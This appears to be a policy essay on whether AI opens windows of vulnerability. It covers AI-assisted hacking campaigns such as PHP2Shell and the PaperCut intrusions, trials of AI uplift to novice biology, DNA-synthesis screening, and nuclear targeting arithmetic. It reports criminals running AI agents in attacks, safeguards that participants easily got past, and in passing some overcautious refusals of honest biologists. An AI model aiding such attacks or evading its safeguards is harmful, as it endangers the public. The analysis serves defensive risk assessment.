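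The attacker broke into many servers, but the known damage at most of them was limited. Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations, though at one of them, an American high school, this took just seven minutes from first access. One of the three methods used relied on Windows flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion, so the final damage could be much greater than what GreyNoise saw.

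It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without AI. Criminals were exploiting the flaws before this campaign began, and WannaCry spread much further in 2017 without AI. Amazon had also reported an AI-assisted campaign of this size in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CJ Moses wrote on Amazon's security blog that a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

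The attacker's DeepSeek model was probably also far less capable than Mythos Preview, since DeepSeek V4-Pro had performed well below frontier models in AISI's tests that July. The campaign is good evidence that AI lets one person attack hundreds of organizations in a day or two, but it does little to support the April warnings, which were about more capable models.

### PHP2Shell and "Black October"

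About 70% of websites run on servers that use the programming language PHP. On 21 October the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called this "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found it before attackers did. Other serious disclosures came at about the same time, including one for the software-development platform GitLab, and people began calling the month "Black October."

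OpenAI's account of the discovery is only partly right. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had flagged one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's security team knew of no way to take over a server with it, worried that each possible fix would break other software, and started and stopped work for months. A review by AI companies raised the alarm in August 2026, and the fix then took about two months, after nearly two years in which very little had happened. For that flaw, AI probably helped mainly by persuading people that an old problem was urgent.

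*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Successful attacks were much rarer. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said that when officials planned the release they "were expecting a much faster track of the attackers."

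Little had changed a week later. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against the company's sensors by 28 October and confirmed two successes, both from one address. Emergency patching cannot explain why so few succeeded, because GreyNoise had deliberately left some sensors vulnerable. Most attempts were probably too crude to work. A skilled attacker with a reliable exploit would also not have wasted it on random servers, so the sensors may have missed the most dangerous attackers.

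Reliable exploits did exist. One researcher said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. The security company Trail of Bits had an unpublished one that its chief executive said worked against standard configurations under load. In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs distinguishes between many attempts, an exploit that works on one server, and mass exploitation that succeeds across many configurations. News reports in the first days often treated these as the same thing.

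The best-documented attack with PHP2Shell took place on 25 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes findings by the Israeli security company Dream. A group with suspected links to China combined PHP2Shell with an older Linux flaw to attack one vendor's firewalls. It found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, got version details from about 5,000, chose 240 as targets, and took full control of 25. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers then stole credentials.

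Dream infers AI's role from indirect evidence. The attackers had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and their nearly 40 scripts were written in a uniform style typical of AI. AI probably helped write the code, but the evidence doesn't show that the group needed the help. State-linked groups had moved quickly before, as when Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

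The attack also shows why early reassurance deserves some caution. On 26 October, SC Media UK reported that nobody had publicly documented a successful attack. Dream's attackers had taken over the firewalls the day before, and the news came out two days later.

The evidence that attackers exploited PHP2Shell before its disclosure is thinner than the headlines suggested. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Amazon's first-hand account describes an attempt that day against one of its decoy servers, from an address on a commercial anonymization network. That was four days before the disclosure, so somebody outside the trusted group may have known about the flaw, or somebody inside it may have been testing. Amazon's summary gives no sign that AI was involved.

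Amazon has much more direct evidence from another set of attacks. Between 3 October and 5 November, AI agents used in criminal campaigns sent its decoys requests that included, apparently by accident, the agents' working memory from those campaigns. The criminals were using ARTEX, an openly available framework for AI-run penetration testing. AI was certainly involved in these attacks, but it is not known how much damage they did.

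At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. A theft that large would be far more costly than anything GreyNoise or Dream documented. Lambert mentions the incident but gives no evidence that it involved AI, and he notes that thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years.

### Lambert's change of mind

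A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trends. He also accused people who warned about open models of making a falsifiable prediction that was about to fail.

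On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thought the April language had been too strong, because the trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products.

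Lambert deserves credit for publicly revisiting his forecast, but his original argument had two weaknesses. First, a month is not long for criminals to adopt a new model, choose targets and get caught by somebody who publishes the evidence. Second, a release in August is a poor test of what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had used the months between to fix flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. The software attackers faced in September was safer than it would have been in April, partly because of the warnings Lambert was criticizing.

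Warnings are harder to judge when they lead people to fix the problem, because the lack of attacks that follows looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Decoys that nobody patches, like GreyNoise's, can partly distinguish the two cases, but they can't show what would have happened to browsers and operating systems without Project Glasswing.

The industry was still arguing about this in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether Black October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

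### Who gains from a warning

Nearly everyone who described these dangers had something to gain. When a laboratory calls its model dangerous, it also implies that the model is powerful. OpenAI's statement about PHP2Shell made the flaws sound grave and products like its own sound like the remedy. GreyNoise, Dream and Blackpoint Cyber sell protection against the attacks they reported, and contractors such as Booz Allen sell to governments that fear those attacks. Sceptics such as Lambert have interests too. He is a prominent supporter of open models and would rather they turned out to be safe.

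The companies' commercial interests are a good reason to ask for the data behind their warnings, but they don't refute the warnings or justify ignoring the data. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, which a company interested only in publicity might not have done, although exclusivity can also be good publicity. GreyNoise published times, addresses and file names that other investigators can check. In October, several security companies spoke against their own commercial interest. Palo Alto Networks' research group withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency was linked to PHP2Shell two days after making it, because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. Sophos said PHP2Shell had not become the mass event that many expected.

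A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders can't check the claim, as with much of the talk about racing China. Someone who wants the United States to build AI faster can cite an alarming Chinese model as the reason, then cite the American response as proof of a race. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared present fears about AI with the bomber and missile gaps. The comparison is a useful warning because self-interest helped inflate those gaps while the United States was ahead, and the best American models also outperformed the best Chinese ones in the published tests of 2026.

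The comparison fails in one important respect, because anyone can now download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, while nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile in 1957. It took about three years to correct the impression left by the Bison bombers over Moscow, but CAISI's private coding test corrected Z.ai's flattering account of GLM-5.2 within the same summer. Tests also corrected underestimates. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's announcement, they showed how good it was at hacking.

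But a test of a model cannot reveal what its owner intends to do with it, and a government's secret models are about as hard to observe as Soviet missile plans were. Claims about published models therefore deserve much more confidence than claims about China's hidden programs or aims, which arguments for a race often depend on.

### Tests for a claimed window

The Cold War errors and the events of 2026 suggest five questions for anyone who claims a window of vulnerability is open or about to open.

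- **A date and a result.** The claim should include what will happen, by when, and what would show that it was wrong.
- **The whole system.** It should cover everything between the new capability and the harm, including the defenses that remain.
- **Stated assumptions.** Readers should be able to see each guess and change it, because several cautious guesses multiplied together can produce a wild result.
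- **Rival estimates in both directions.** Somebody competent should have argued that the danger is larger, and somebody else that it is smaller. Team B was asked only for the first.
- **Disclosed interests.** Readers should know who gains if people believe the claim.

Anthropic's April warning that it would "not be long" before the capability spread set only a loose deadline, though the capability did spread within five months. The warning gave no date or threshold for "could be severe."

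The warning also goes straight from one component of an attack, a model that can build exploits, to the fallout for whole economies. A forecast of harm has to estimate each of the steps in between. In the attack on the firewalls, the group started with about 19,000 exposed devices and ended with 25, because most did not reveal their version, ran the wrong one or were in countries that did not interest the attackers. Anthropic's sentence includes an assumption that AI progress will continue at its present rate, but none about how fast defenders would patch or how many criminals would adopt the new tools.

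Competing estimates of the model's abilities soon appeared, and Epoch AI's range of 3 to 13 months allows for error in either direction. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable estimate of the harm, so people mostly argued in public over whether the outcome would be "disaster" or "fine." Anthropic had a clear interest in the matter because the warning was about its own product.

The same warning could have included predictions specific enough for events to contradict, such as that by the end of October 2026 an open-weight model would build a working attack on a current version of a major browser, and that by April 2027 criminals using such a model would break into at least 1,000 organizations in one campaign. The first would have come true, because Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to build such an attack on Firefox in October. The second would still be undecided, with PaperCut's 395 organizations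 as a point of comparison. These thresholds are only illustrative, but a government setting its budget in April would have learned more from them than from the word "severe."

These tests are better for judging how much to rely on a claim than whether it is true, so a claim that fails some of them may still prove right. Mowshowitz, for example, gave no date for the chaos he warned of, and it may still come.

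### When is it worth acting on an uncertain warning?

Defenders often have to act before anyone can judge the warning. Let p be the chance of suffering the attack if they do nothing, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of the expected loss that the response would prevent. Let C be what the response costs and H the harm it does, such as an outage or a faulty update. Acting pays on average if

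p × r × L > C + H

The defenders incur C and H even when the warning is false, but they get the benefit on the left only if the attack would have happened.

A hypothetical online shop reads about PHP2Shell on the first day. A break-in would cost it $500,000. The fix costs $5,000, including the risk that it breaks something, but the shop needs a day to test it. If 40% of the expected loss falls on that first day, patching prevents the other 60%. The shop could also go offline until the fix is ready, which would prevent the first day's 40% but lose $60,000 in sales.

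| Chance of a break-in if the shop does nothing | Expected cost of doing nothing | Patch and stay online | Go offline, then patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $7,000 | $65,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 40% | $200,000 | $85,000 | $65,000 |

Patching is worthwhile once the chance of the predicted harm exceeds about 1.7%, while going offline as well is worthwhile only above 30%. A warning can therefore be credible enough to justify a minor precaution but far from credible enough to justify a disruptive one. Arguing about whether to "take it seriously" obscures that difference.

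A defender's decision should rest on its own chance of being breached, which may be far from the average. About one in ten of the 240 firewalls that suited the attackers Dream described were breached, compared with about one in 760 of all 19,000 exposed firewalls. Owners didn't know on the first day which group they were in, but those in the first had good reason to rush, while for those in the second this particular attack would hardly have justified paying overtime.

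In October, many organizations chose the expensive response. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on the day of the disclosure. They had to decide before anyone knew how few attacks would succeed, so the low number doesn't show that they overreacted. If a break-in would cost a bank a hundred times as much as it would cost the shop, and an outage ten times as much, going offline is worthwhile for the bank when the chance of a break-in is above 3%. On 21 October, with German officials expecting attackers to move quickly, 3% was not an absurd estimate. For a small website holding nothing valuable, going offline was probably an overreaction.

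A response can also harm other people. Chainguard, a company that supplies patched open-source software, shipped PHP fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny. The early release protected Chainguard's customers but could have revealed the flaws to attackers while most servers still had no fix. One attempt on Amazon's decoy suggests that someone may already have had the exploit. If attackers did have it, the early release revealed less than Barnes fears, but one attempt was weak evidence for releasing early.

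Between states, the response can change p, the probability of serious harm. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a rival will use AI to do it serious harm, and its crash program frightens the rival into an effort that raises the chance to 15%. The program must then prevent a third of the damage just to break even, not counting its cost. A hospital that installs a patch doesn't have this problem, because the patch gives criminals no new reason to attack.

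## Why might the gap be longer for biological weapons?

The gap might be longer because defenses against disease have to reach people one at a time. A vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics, whereas a software fix can be distributed online. Attackers also face slow physical work, since a model can't supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill. It is therefore much harder to estimate when AI could give a novice a biological weapon than when it could give them a hacking skill. Defense lead times are easier to estimate, and most are long.

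### Why people can't be patched

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, and every copy of that release cost almost nothing. The vaccine company Moderna was nearly as quick to settle on a design for its COVID-19 vaccine, which it did on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until 18 December. Nearly all of those eleven months went into testing it on people and learning to make it in quantity, so AI could have sped up the design and still made little difference to the total time.

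A contagious disease can also spread from one infected person without further work by the attacker, whereas the PaperCut attacker had to break into each of the 440 servers. The harm can therefore grow far faster than the length of the window. If infections doubled every week, for example, a four-week delay in defenses would mean 16 times as many cases, and a twelve-week delay would mean about 4,000 times as many.

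On the other hand, an attacker has to complete many steps in a row, and failure at any one can end the attempt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s still failed. A contagious disease may also reach the attacker's own country and supporters. That probably discourages most states and many terrorists, but not a group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

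### What the laboratory trials found

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

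Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but chance could explain both differences. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

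That interval includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. However, it used models from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

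A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures. It draws on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from one of the tasks, which was to assemble DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method of joining them in their last attempt. Of the 29 who therefore had a chance of succeeding at the bench, 12 (41%) did. If the other 31 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work.

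Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as a measure of current models. But DNA assembly was only one of the three core tasks, and repeating the whole trial with a current model would be a better test. Rodriguez works with SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks and so has some interest in finding that they are serious. The original trial had funders on both sides of the argument, including an AI industry group and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

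### Why written tests show larger effects

AI helps novices much more when the task is to write something. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely," which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the figure to 54%, or 2.7 times as many.

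AISI checked some of the AI-written protocols in a laboratory, which shows that the instructions can work, but not that the novices could have carried them out. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That would be important evidence against a reassuring reading of the American trial, but it comes from internal studies. Without their success rates and a comparison group, it is hard to know how much AI contributed to the novices' success.

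*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect, using written questions and computer exercises. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The groups were small, with 10 people answering written questions and 47 doing the computing tasks. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review, points out that the novices with AI were still right only about 17% of the time.

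Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. As people get better at using AI, the effect could grow even if the models stay the same. Safeguards gave little protection in this study, since almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

### How hard is laboratory work to learn?

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term lumps together very different abilities. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models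 Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) similarly warns that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry to make a bomb.

The trial supports half of this argument. About 62% of all participants managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult for beginners. But only 9 of the 153 completed the core sequence, after up to 156 hours each. Each skill may be learnable in weeks even if most people who try the whole sequence fail. A few determined people with more time might still succeed, and the trial was too short to show how many.

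Automation could eventually remove some of the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the machines. People built and stocked the laboratory and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Anyone who wanted to use this kind of automation would need access to such a laboratory, so its owners can check who is asking and what they want to do.

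Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now run some biological design software themselves, which lets experts test many more designs. In Anthropic's own test of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans with the model than without it, though the graders found none fully workable. Such experts are far rarer than novices but need much less help. Trials of novices could therefore miss the group that becomes dangerous first.

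### What the developers assume

AI developers write their safety thresholds mainly with novices in mind. In 2025, OpenAI's threshold was meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, and Anthropic's was significant help to people with a basic technical background. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because testing could not rule out such help. In effect, these companies assume that their best models may have crossed the threshold, although they have not shown that the models did.

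According to Zhang and colleagues, for example, Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards partly because the company's own trials had found that it notably helped with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues then gave Opus 4 and rival models to novices in a laboratory and saw no clear effect on whether the novices finished their tasks. The precaution was still reasonable, since Anthropic had to decide before that trial was run. Team B also treated missing evidence as a danger sign, but it used the argument to support a large military program. Anthropic's precaution mostly led to some extra work for the company and some wrongly refused requests from honest biologists.

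Nobody can reliably estimate A for biology. The trials have not identified a model that enables a novice to carry out a successful attack, and nobody has shown what score on a written test would indicate that a model can do this. Analysts can estimate how long an open-weight model takes to match a given score, but not whether a model with that score would make a novice capable of an attack.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

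Companies make DNA to order for laboratories worldwide. Screening means comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This layer of defense is attractive because it works before anyone falls ill and restricts access to a physical material that an AI model cannot provide.

The history of nucleic acid screening shows that a defense can be available long before anyone is required to use it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces that history to 2002, when scientists synthesized poliovirus and showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, but using it remained voluntary. The United States issued its first policy with outside verification and real penalties on 5 November 2026, and it takes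 full effect in October 2027. Usable software therefore existed within a few years of the poliovirus synthesis, but requiring even part of the market to use it will have taken about 25 years.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation.

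The large gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. In June, life scientists, security experts and former officials asked for mandatory screening in an open letter, which GEN covered in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

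*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, relays other objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks its minimum length leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one way to alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST, the standards agency that must run it, will get enough money.

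Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asked suppliers to screen voluntarily. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but not for suppliers that do little business in the United States.

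Suppose a frontier model first gave novices dangerous help on 5 December 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data putting open-weight models four to eight months behind frontier models, so A would fall between April and August 2027. The American rules take full effect about ten months after the December date, which leaves a rough window of two to six months for the buyers they cover.

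Attackers are unlikely to be federal grantees, though, so the rest of the market matters more. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers and that 90% catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If suppliers met those goals during 2030, the window would last about 29 to 45 months. The lag in this calculation comes from general tests rather than biological ones, and the starting date is invented, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing that the political timetable matters far more than whether open models are four or eight months behind.

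Even then, the protection would be incomplete. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those would catch a dangerous one, an attacker's order to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. That might be adequate to deter a cautious attacker, especially if police learn of the attempt, but it would be a poor last line of defense.

### Detecting an outbreak

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019, and the virus's genome became public about a month later, on 11 January 2020. That was fairly fast for a new disease, but the virus had already spread well beyond the first cases. A disease with a longer symptom-free period could spread for much longer before doctors noticed anything unusual.

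Routine genetic sequencing of sewage or of samples from travelers could detect a new pathogen without a doctor having to recognize it first. The time saved would depend on how many places take part, how common the infection has to be before sequencing detects it, and how quickly someone acts on the result, so no single estimate applies generally. A system tested on familiar viruses may also do worse with an unfamiliar one.

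*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring systems. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further and calls the American system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats." If that is right, more funding for the same agencies would not be enough to shorten this part of D.

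### Protective equipment and clean air

Good respirators filter out airborne particles whatever pathogen they contain, so a government can buy them before it knows what the threat is. If the stock is already in hospitals and workplaces, handing it out could take only days. Without a stock, the government has to wait for factories to expand while other countries are trying to do the same. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic.

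Stockpiled respirators protect people only if they know that an outbreak has started, have a respirator that fits, and wear it properly for weeks. Power workers, nurses and food distributors would need respirators most, because their absence would harm people who never caught the disease. A stockpile for these workers would be much smaller than one for a whole population, so a government could probably build it much sooner.

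Better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can remove or inactivate many airborne pathogens in a room without its occupants having to do anything. A portable filter takes minutes to install, but fitting out a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years of building work. No country has done it on that scale, so any estimate of how long it would take nationally would be a guess. None of these measures would do much against a disease that spread mainly through food, water or insects.

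### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines have the best-documented lead time. Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome became public. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The plan depends on doing much of the work beforehand, such as developing prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses and maintaining clinical trial networks and factories that can switch products.

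Even after a vaccine is authorized, it takes months to protect a population. After Britain authorized its first Covid-19 vaccine, it took almost five months to give half its population a first dose. Reaching half the world's population took about eleven months, and by then only about 4% of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The window formula fits this layer if month 0 is the start of the outbreak. A is zero because the attack has already happened. Work on a specific vaccine starts when scientists have the genome, about a month after the outbreak begins if detection is as quick as it was for COVID-19. The table is based on the assumption that distribution also takes as long as it did for COVID-19.

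| Speed of development | Window until first authorization | Until half of Britain has a first dose | Until half the world has a first dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (326 days) | 12 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| 100 Days Mission (100 days) | 4 months | 9 months | 15 months |

Meeting the target would shorten the first window by two-thirds but the last by only about one-third. Governments that want to protect most people sooner therefore need to work on manufacturing and delivery as well as on design and trials. These figures do not estimate when the defense becomes adequate as defined here, because the threshold of half the population is arbitrary and one dose gives incomplete protection.

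COVID-19 was also a favorable case in some respects. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and the first vaccines worked better than many people had expected. HIV still has no vaccine after more than forty years of research. The gap for a pathogen that nobody has identified could therefore last longer than 23 months, and it may have no upper limit.

Treatments vary just as much in how long they take to arrive. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already had, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Paxlovid, a pill developed to attack the virus itself, reached American patients only in December 2021. Factories already make existing drugs, but doctors don't know whether one helps against a new disease until someone tests it. A large trial can start within days if hospitals have agreed on the procedures in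 advance.

### Does offense now have the advantage?

Many people who worry about biological weapons believe the gap is longer for them because attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people. The attacker also chooses the pathogen and the time, and defenders can't begin a specific vaccine until they know what the pathogen is. There is therefore no adaptation buffer for developing that vaccine, even if someone foresaw early on that some kind of attack was possible. If AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs, more people will have these advantages.

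The best reply is that defenders can prepare before they know which pathogen they face. Respirators, clean air, sewage sequencing, trial networks and spare factory capacity help against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of. Work on them can start years before an attack, which makes s negative in the window formula. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that using AI to expand these solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats AI creates. AI could help to design vaccines and spot odd patterns in sequencing data, but it would do less to speed up the slow parts, such as installing filters and recruiting people for trials.

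This reply shows that defenders could close much of the gap, but not that they are doing so. Most of the general defenses are familiar technology that governments have been slow to buy. The argument that attackers have the advantage has a similar weakness, because it compares what an attacker might do with what defenders have done so far. Neither side can settle the question by citing how fast the technology is improving.

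General defenses also waste less money if the warning turns out to be wrong. Cleaner air would reduce ordinary flu every winter, whereas a hardened missile silo has little use if the attack never comes. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness partly because the next pandemic may be natural. A government that doubts AI will ever help a terrorist can still have good reason to buy these defenses, but it would have much less reason to stockpile a vaccine against one engineered pathogen that might never exist.

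## Could AI open a window between nuclear-armed states?

AI could open a window of vulnerability between nuclear-armed states, but probably not one wide enough for a safe first strike, at least in the next several years. AI is likely to make some nuclear weapons much easier to find, but an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once, with an untested plan. The more immediate danger is that a government wrongly believes a window is coming and acts rashly.

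Second-strike capability is the most important defense between nuclear powers. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say an attacker could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all of its weapons, cutting the communications its leaders need to order retaliation, or intercepting the missiles that survive.

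### Finding submarines

A submarine can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that reveal little on their own, such as faint sounds, slight magnetic disturbances from steel hulls, and surface wakes that radar satellites can sometimes detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that a country with a large AI lead could afford to do this on a huge scale by the mid-2030s. It would search the oceans with radar satellites and with lasers that can detect submarines down to about 200 meters, then follow the submarines with underwater drones.

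Each method has limits. Submarines leave visible wakes only in some conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and today's underwater drones have little endurance. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they can protect the submarines and interfere with an enemy's sensors. Tom Stefanick concludes, in a study cited by Winter-Levy, that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

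A partial window of this kind has opened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the US Navy never tracked its submarines well enough to disarm it.

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of sinking all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one escapes, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances would not really be independent, because a trick that hides one submarine from the attacker's software might hide the others too. With the same odds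 for each submarine, the attacker would then sink all ten more often, but if it failed, several submarines would probably survive instead of one.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud cover. AI is well suited to finding them. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has shown many of its launchers in public parades, which provide pictures for training the software.

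A picture shows only where a truck was. Suppose it drives off at v kilometers per hour in an unknown direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometers. If the warheads arrive t hours after the picture, the truck is somewhere in a circle with a radius of vt kilometers. Covering that circle takes at least

(vt / 3)²

warheads. The speeds and times in the table are invented, apart from the missile flight times.

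| Analysis time and missile flight time | Warheads per truck at 40 km/h | Warheads per truck at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes + 30 minutes | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 minute + 30 minutes | 47 | 190 |
| 1 minute + 10 minutes | 6 | 24 |

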